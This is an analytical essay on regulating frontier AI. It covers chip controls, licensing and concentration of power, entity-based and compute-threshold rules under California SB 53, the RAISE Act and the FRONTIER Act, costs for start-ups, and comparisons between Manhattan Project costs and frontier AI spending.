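AI chips are general-purpose. The same machines can train a chatbot, search for drugs or model the climate, often for customers who want their work kept secret. To find a forbidden training run, an inspector has to learn something about every job. Nobody has yet demonstrated a way to identify the dangerous jobs while keeping the others private. Controlling chips as tightly as uranium would therefore intrude much more on people's lives than controlling uranium does. This does not rule out some regulation, such as export controls and checks on who buys chips, but stricter controls would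 intrude more.

Horowitz and Kahn extend the point about generality by noting that more physicists with doctorates would also make it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, yet governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons. The comparison is weak because a model can be copied in minutes, while a physicist takes years to train.

Alexander's essay is the best reply. He defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to control AI chips jointly. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Alexander compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which also cover factories and buyers. Those rules infuriate doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would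 call the result a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from the middle of American industries in strictness of regulation to about the 95th percentile.

Ordinary devices would be exempt. A single H100 costs about $40,000, so any device that costs less does not contain one. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, and nobody could use that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even with specialised chips.

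Given these numbers, people need not fear having to get a licence for a laptop. The comparison with medicines is less comforting, because rules on medicines do reach individuals. Pharmacies enter each patient's prescription in a database. Chip rules can be limited to data centres only while dangerous training requires one. If a single rack of machines becomes enough, the government will have to give up or look much more closely at small customers. Alexander also concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom in a way that does not depend on surveillance, by forbidding the training of new open-weight models after 2030.

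### Power for companies and for the state

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that licences would leave a few companies in charge of the best models. If thousands of applications use the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with that model, the same person may be turned down everywhere. The model's owner also gains unusual influence over what people can say and what they believe. The licensed companies could also use their position to dominate policy debates, dismissing outside critics as uninformed. Stanford HAI adds that the burden of a licence would fall hardest on developers with the least money, including some who do useful safety research.

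In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger of a single dominant model to that of the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also warn that researchers at only a few companies would have the close access to leading models that safety work needs.

By 2026 they were at least as worried about the state. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, they argue, a government would have to decide which models companies may release, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit where researchers can work. They describe earlier attempts at such control. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal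 investigation into a programmer who had released some. Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it, and courts and later administrations undid the encryption rules, which would have hampered online banking and shopping.

Secrecy makes such discretion worse. By October 2026, the Trump administration had not published the framework behind that year's approval system, so outsiders could not tell which models the system covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). At the extreme, a government that controlled most of the world's AI chips might use them to make itself impossible to remove from power.

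The usual answer is that power over AI is already concentrated. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of the leading AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each executive can decide to release a model that other people may use to do great harm, although none can kill millions in half an hour. Without a licensing requirement, nobody outside the company has to approve the release.

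Alexander thinks one company may come to dominate AI if governments do nothing. Plan A tries to prevent this by making companies publish their research, so that others with enough computing power can build comparable models. It forecasts about ten companies in 2035 with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power, spread over three to six countries. But Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never require anyone to publish research. This matters because whoever grants the licences will also have a large say in whether the safeguards are kept.

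Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In 2023 they wanted a wider range of academics, companies and charities to build and evaluate leading models. They now propose defending against hacking by rewarding people who report software flaws and by providing AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, they would have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker used a licensed model, a stolen model or no model.

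Narayanan and Kapoor point to a precedent in security software. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match, and defenders have made good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and that the US government has done little so far to build resilience. They also accept that restricting access to the strongest models may help in the short run by giving defenders time. This brings them close to supporters of chip controls, who also want to use the delay to repair software. The two sides disagree mainly about how much power a delay of a few months justifies.

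### Objections that would outlast success

Several of these objections are forecasts that evidence could overturn. If cheap models stay years behind the frontier, a licence can gain more time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips, Horowitz and Kahn's cartel would have something to withhold after all. A reliable way to verify what a data centre is being used for, without reading its customers' data, would weaken both Koonin's case and the objection from generality. On each of these points, the outcome could also be worse for licensing than its critics expect.

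*AI as Normal Technology* also objects to licensing on principle. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Even a licensing system that prevented every unlicensed training run would violate this rule if its justification were a disputed theory about machines escaping control, which they regard as speculative. Evidence can weaken this objection by making a belief harder to reject. They already accept that criminals can misuse AI for hacking, and dispute only how to respond.

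The objection that licensing concentrates power is different, because it gets stronger as licensing gets more effective. If anyone can train a good model cheaply and in secret, licensing cannot protect the incumbents for long, though it may still handicap rivals who obey the law. If the government can find and stop every unlicensed developer, the approved companies compete only with one another, and the officials who choose them keep that power even if training gets cheaper.

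## Regulating only the largest companies, and what that means for start-ups

Some policymakers want to place legal duties only on the few AI developers that spend the most, mainly to publish safety plans, report accidents and let outsiders check their work. No company would need permission before training or releasing a model. This partly answers the objection that licensing concentrates power, because officials would not choose which companies may compete. But they also could not block a model by refusing a licence.

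California passed a law of this kind in 2025. Ziosi (2026) calls the approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check the results. Legislators also hope to learn what a stricter law would need to contain.

### Companies as the unit of regulation

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest using a company's spending to decide whether the law covers it. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative, and legislators could count spending on compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms make frontier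 systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer regulating the largest companies to setting a compute threshold because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Part of these models' ability comes from the compute used during inference, which a training compute threshold doesn't measure.

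Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers used to spend about 99 per cent of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, observers thought later stages took 10 to 20 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning after release, every use of it might count as training. A company could also use a covered model to design a more efficient successor whose training compute falls below the threshold. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

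Most of these problems matter only to a developer near the threshold. Counting a crashed run twice, for example, makes no difference to a company that has used ten times the threshold amount of computing power. The successor model is a more serious problem, because a developer could reach the frontier while staying well below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might guard its training methods badly, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows a lot about pathogens. Rules for individual models also have to define a "new" model, although developers constantly adjust existing ones. A rule for companies could instead require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision.

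The paper's main precedent is finance. The law supervises banks themselves because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas it approves drugs individually because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. A bank also needs a charter before it can open, so the comparison supports a further point that Ball and Ramakrishnan don't draw from it, that supervision of companies can start with permission. They acknowledge that their trigger could be combined with anything from simple disclosure to the licences and constant inspections of a nuclear plant, but they take no position on which of these legislators should choose.

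A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. If cheap models could help people make biological weapons, a rule for big spenders would miss many of the developers that mattered. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so Ball and Ramakrishnan would put money into protecting infrastructure instead. Their proposal therefore covers the most expensive models and leaves cheaper ones of similar ability largely unregulated.

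### Where the laws draw the line

Most thresholds in force or under discussion at the end of 2026 combine compute with some measure of a company's size, and no major law yet sets its threshold by spending alone.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In force |
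| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with higher tiers for big spenders | Transparency and incident reports, then audits, then continuous outside assessment | House bill under revision |
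| SAFE AI Act | No threshold in the November announcement | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Outline only |

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would cross it after about two weeks. Above the threshold, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. None of these duties requires the developer to get the Commission's approval before release.

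California's SB 53 has two tiers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when releasing it. For smaller companies, the report must cover little more than the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

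Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to release a model. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch".

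Under the incident rules, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. But a report would be most useful before anyone has used the stolen model, while other companies and the police still have time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature replaced this test with California's. The state's financial regulator will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency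 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Penalties cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill starts from California's threshold and adds two higher tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The "large" tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The thresholds for the "very large" tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

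Under the bill, large developers would publish a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements and pay for an annual independent audit. Very large developers would also hire an outside organisation to assess their precautions continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time. A new official in the Commerce Department would license these assessors, but the developers themselves would not need a licence.

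Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard so open that two competent assessors could easily disagree. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that credit-rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the industry. These reports might expose a conflict of interest, but the developer would still choose its own assessor.

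The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

An applicant for a licence has to persuade the government that its model is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing. Officials would depend on the reports and assessments to learn of the danger in time. An order, like the loss of a licence, would achieve little once a model's weights were public. The power is broader than a licence for release in that it covers models that a company never offers to customers. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model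 because of an imminent catastrophe, which might rule out some uses of the unpublished approval system that the Trump administration ran in 2026.

Trahan released an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their outline of the SAFE AI Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office. The clearest difference is that the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override the main parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

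Some campaigners think disclosure and audits are not enough. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The FRONTIER Act moves in that direction, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it leaves developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The group also warned that the Act would override state laws immediately, while the audit market would take years to set up. Delaying the clause that overrides state laws would fix the timing. The first objection challenges the middle position itself, because a government that wants to decide whether a model is released needs something close to a licence.

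Others worry that even disclosure rules will spread to small companies. A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, which leaked in October 2026, would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised the same draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both criticisms could be right, because a bill can cover many companies while requiring little of each.

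### How many developers the rules would cover

Sacks's worry depends on how quickly developers cross a fixed threshold for training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both 90 per cent ranges). The research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, so even the low end of the forecast implies that the number would more than triple in three and a half years. These counts are estimates, because many developers do not publish their training compute.

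Regulating companies rather than models has a practical advantage, because one developer can train a dozen models without adding to the list of firms a regulator has to watch. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps a few others. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke of a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

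The threshold could also rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. Like any rising threshold, such a rule would eventually exempt models that were still dangerous. A developer also could not be sure whether the rule would cover its model if a rival was about to finish a larger run.

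Existing measures rely on officials to update the thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, aiming for definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but includes no explicit power to lower them. Raising them would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper, but if small models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would probably have to pass another law. California's legislators likewise wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

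### Start-ups that train, adapt or buy access

The effect on start-ups depends on what they do. A few raise billions of dollars to train frontier models. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and kept it in-house, California would require it to report safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to publish a transparency report, because it had not released the model, and it would not need a safety framework, because it had no revenue. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers would not apply to it either until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent.

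Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover a company as soon as it spent $1 billion on research in a year. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a firm can afford lawyers and auditors, but a poor measure of what it might build. Spending is a better measure of both, since a company that can pay for a billion dollars of research can also pay for an audit.

Many more start-ups adapt a model that someone else has trained. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, has done this with Chinese open-weight models. Under California's SB 53, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If a start-up uses 10²⁴ operations to adjust a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train, it has used about a hundredth of the threshold and has no obligations as a frontier developer.

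The summary of the FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts the original training run together with any later "substantial modification", and covers any entity that "has trained" such a model. On a broad reading, a small company that substantially modified a large open-weight model would become a frontier developer and have to publish reports. The sponsors presumably do not intend this, and a sentence like California's would rule it out. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

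Other start-ups train no models themselves and pay to use existing ones. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product writes software from a user's description, built its business this way. The duties for frontier developers do not apply to such a firm, but it still has to obey data protection and consumer law, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI. The indirect risk may be larger, because an emergency order against its supplier could take its product offline overnight. A start-up that can switch between suppliers is better protected, although many start-ups also depend on a few cloud companies for chips.

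### The cost of complying and the cost of waiting

If start-ups had to get licences like those for nuclear reactors, few could afford them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants for its staff's time. In 2025 it charged $318 an hour, or $148 for developers of advanced reactors. At the full rate, one reviewer who spends 2,000 hours a year on an application costs the applicant $636,000 a year.

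The applicant's own work usually costs far more. NuScale, a company founded in 2007 to build small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. It said that preparing the application had cost over $500 million and taken more than 2 million hours of labour, equivalent to about 1,000 people working for a year. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020 and certified the design in January 2023, six years after the application. Building a plant to that design still required a further licence for the site.

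The disclosure laws cost much less. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If it employed 20 people on compliance at $500,000 each a year and paid $5 million a year for audits, it would spend $45 million over those three years, or 4.5 per cent of its AI spending. These staffing and audit figures are assumptions and are probably high. For a very large developer, the same costs would be less than half of one per cent of AI spending. Fixed costs favour the biggest companies under any rule, which is a good reason to keep the tiers.

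Waiting for a licence would hurt an AI company more than paying fees would. NuScale could still sell a reactor designed six years earlier, but a model that waited even one year for approval would probably be obsolete. California lets a company publish its report on the day of release, so its law causes no delay. An AI regulator could set a deadline of a few weeks, but it would then have to judge an unfamiliar system in much less time than the NRC spent reviewing NuScale's reactor. Licensing only the largest developers would spare small firms most of this burden, but not a start-up that wanted to catch up with the leaders.

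### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

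This limits what a licence for American developers could achieve. If the licence made American models more expensive or delayed their release, some start-ups would switch to Chinese models, whose developers had never applied for one. The government would lose oversight of the models those start-ups used, and American developers would lose customers. Disclosure rules give start-ups much less reason to switch because they add little cost and no delay, but they do not make the Chinese models any safer.

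Congress can write a law that covers foreign developers, and the FRONTIER Act would apply to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". But a fine of $1 million a day would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets. American officials could more easily regulate the businesses that use the company's model, or the cloud services that host it. The House chairs' proposed ban on federal contractors would do some of this. Extending that ban to everyone would turn a rule for a handful of developers into one for thousands of their customers, including the start-ups that the thresholds were meant to spare.

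## What a nuclear weapons programme costs and what frontier AI costs

Supporters of licensing rely heavily on the argument that if a frontier model costs billions of dollars, few organisations can build one and a government can find them all. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It is fairer to compare the project with a frontier model, and later, smaller weapons programmes with the models that followed, before looking at the whole AI industry. People often compare the project instead with a year's investment by that industry, or with a cheap model from a company that trails the leaders.

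### The first bombs

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, according to a study of American nuclear weapons costs by Brookings, a think tank. Most of the money paid for factories. Almost 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and 21 per cent to Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received less than 4 per cent.

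American consumer prices are now nearly nineteen times their 1944 level, which makes the wartime total about $35 billion in today's money. The Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, counted $2.2 billion up to 1946 and converted it to $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $33 billion now. Brookings used a larger inflation adjustment, which would put its figure at about $45 billion today.

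The project also needed a large workforce. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report showing that the project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. Turnover was high. Builders at Hanford left at an average rate of 20 per cent a month, and by the end of 1946 the contractors had hired about 610,000 people. Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. Los Alamos and its related sites employed a couple of thousand at most.

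Even so, the United States could easily afford it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of national output in its most expensive year. Brookings notes that the country spent about three times as much on tanks.

### Later weapons programmes

Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet Union, the second country to build a bomb, used about 600,000 people, roughly the same share of its population as the United States had. Some later programmes were far smaller.

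South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and parts of a seventh before giving them up. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Armscor, the state arms company that ran most of the work, employed about 100 people on it in the early 1980s, of whom about 20 built the devices. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, with about half directly involved in weapons work. Annual running costs rose from about 10 million rand to between 20 and 25 million. The institute converted these sums to $2.9 million and to between $5.9 million and $7.4 million at mid-1990s exchange rates, which understates the early costs because the rand was worth about a dollar in those early years. At the exchange rates of the time, the programme cost very roughly $20 million to $35 million a year in today's money.

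These sums leave out the enrichment plant that supplied the uranium, and obtaining the uranium was the hardest part. South Africa also started with a civil nuclear programme that other countries had helped to build. The full cost was higher, though the institute still describes it as a tiny fraction of the defence budget.

Uranium enrichment has become much cheaper since 1945. The largest enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost $512 million during the war, or nearly $10 billion today. It employed some 12,000 people at its peak, and by 1945 it used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now develop basic centrifuges without foreign help. He estimates that a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million in 2014 prices, or about $28 million today (quoted in Milan's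 blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it.

On those figures, the price of a plant fell by a factor of more than 300, but the comparison is rough. The plants differed in capacity, and Kemp's estimate covers only the plant, not the earlier research, the weapon or its delivery system. Even if the whole programme cost ten times as much as the plant, most governments could afford it.

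### One frontier model

The closest AI counterpart to the first bombs is a model that sets a new frontier. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, lists Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI as the largest training run on record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs have probably taken place since.

The cost of such a run follows from the number of chip-hours it needs. Assume, as in the earlier example, chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and achieve 40 per cent of that:

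5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. The run would cost about $700 million at $2 an hour, and between about $520 million and $1 billion across their full range. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which show that the most expensive run so far also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

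To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 145,000 chips. The earlier 20,000-chip cluster drew 25 megawatts, so at the same rate these chips would draw about 180 megawatts before cooling, or some 430 million kilowatt-hours over the whole run. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American industrial price that Epoch AI uses, the electricity would cost about $36 million, or 5 per cent of the total. The need for power therefore restricts a company's choice of training site much more than its ability to afford the training.

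The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 per cent of it went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. By Epoch AI's account, OpenAI projected that this budget would reach about $9 billion in 2025. Counting only the final run therefore leaves out most of the cost, just as counting only the uranium in the bombs would leave out the years of work on how to produce it.

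Research staff are also a large expense. An older Epoch AI study of several models found that they accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, compared with 47 to 67 per cent for hardware and 2 to 6 per cent for energy. Yet dividing each company's revenue by its revenue per employee suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have only a few thousand employees each. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Anthropic had recently reported revenue of $30 billion a year and OpenAI $2 billion a month, according to *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* on the trade blog SaaStr.

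A frontier AI company's staff is a small fraction of the Manhattan Project's wartime workforce, but most of that workforce was building or running the plants. AI companies buy or rent the equivalent of those plants from chipmakers, builders and cloud companies, so the workers who build and run them are not on the AI companies' payrolls. Los Alamos is a better comparison for an AI laboratory, and the two are roughly similar in size.

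### The sites and the yearly bills

A frontier developer also needs access to very large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a site with one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build. Owning such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs, when the upfront cost is spread over the useful lives of the servers, networks and buildings.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, as the largest, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second with 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects four out of five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site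 under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that a Microsoft Fairwater site would cost more than $100 billion.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, which Epoch AI had forecast would match that of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. At 40 per cent efficiency, a site of that size could repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Either the undisclosed training runs of 2026 are much larger than the published estimates, or most of the capacity is used for something else, and probably both.

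The leading developers' yearly bills have grown just as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Both totals include inference for paying customers, so they show how much computing power a company now has to finance to train and sell frontier models, rather than the cost of a single model.

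### Models that follow the frontier

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies some distance behind the frontier, made a rare disclosure of their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the most recent year reported, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23 per cent of MiniMax's total (about $32 million) and 12 per cent of Z.ai's (about $27 million). OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost 35 times as much as MiniMax's.

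Followers may save money because they can skip many of the experiments, learning instead from published research, rumours and the behaviour of leading models. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. If followers skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets. That is true of MiniMax, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

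The figures leave out salaries and, in Z.ai's case, any computers it owns. Neither company had matched frontier models, so $141 million is not the price of copying OpenAI's best model. Still, a great many firms could afford that sum, while only a few governments are interested in Kemp's cheap enrichment plant.

### The whole industry

Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, about $740 billion, is 21 times the cost of the Manhattan Project if that cost is adjusted for inflation to $35 billion. Using the other inflation adjustments, the multiple is between 16 and 22.

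| Item | Cost in billions of dollars | Manhattan Projects |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 0.7 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | 5 | 0.14 |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | 38 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's computing, one year at the rate of late 2026 | 40 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 | 740 | 21 |

The spending in the last row is about a thousand times the figure in the first, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a model. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that some of it goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity and on maintaining existing systems, rather than directly on new computing power. The machines the companies buy will work for several years and train many models. Much of their time will go to inference and to ordinary business uses such as advertising. Epoch AI finds that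 most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers.

Adjusting only for prices also exaggerates the gap, because the American economy has grown so much. Spending in 1944 was $939 million, about half the wartime total, according to a table from the project's official history that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. If that peak year took 0.4 per cent of national output, the whole project took about 0.8 per cent of one year's output. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that 0.4 per cent would now be about $122 billion. The whole project would then equate to about $245 billion, and the four companies' plans to three Manhattan Projects rather than 21.

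Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Because this investment supports an entire industry and the Manhattan Project produced only a handful of bombs, a fairer comparison would be with the weapons complex that the United States built during the Cold War.

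No AI company controls anything close to the whole sum. Today's industry differs from a Manhattan Project mainly in that rival companies own the machines. Berg and Ho estimated that if the American government pooled the country's AI chips in a single project, the largest project would have four or five times as much computing power as before, even without extra chips. With heavy investment, they estimated, it could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

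### Private money

The American government paid for the first bombs and was their only customer. The project could be kept secret because few people had to approve the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, an early estimate put the cost at $148 million. By February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project had given War Department officials practically unlimited funding. The government could control the work by withholding money, so it didn't need a licensing system.

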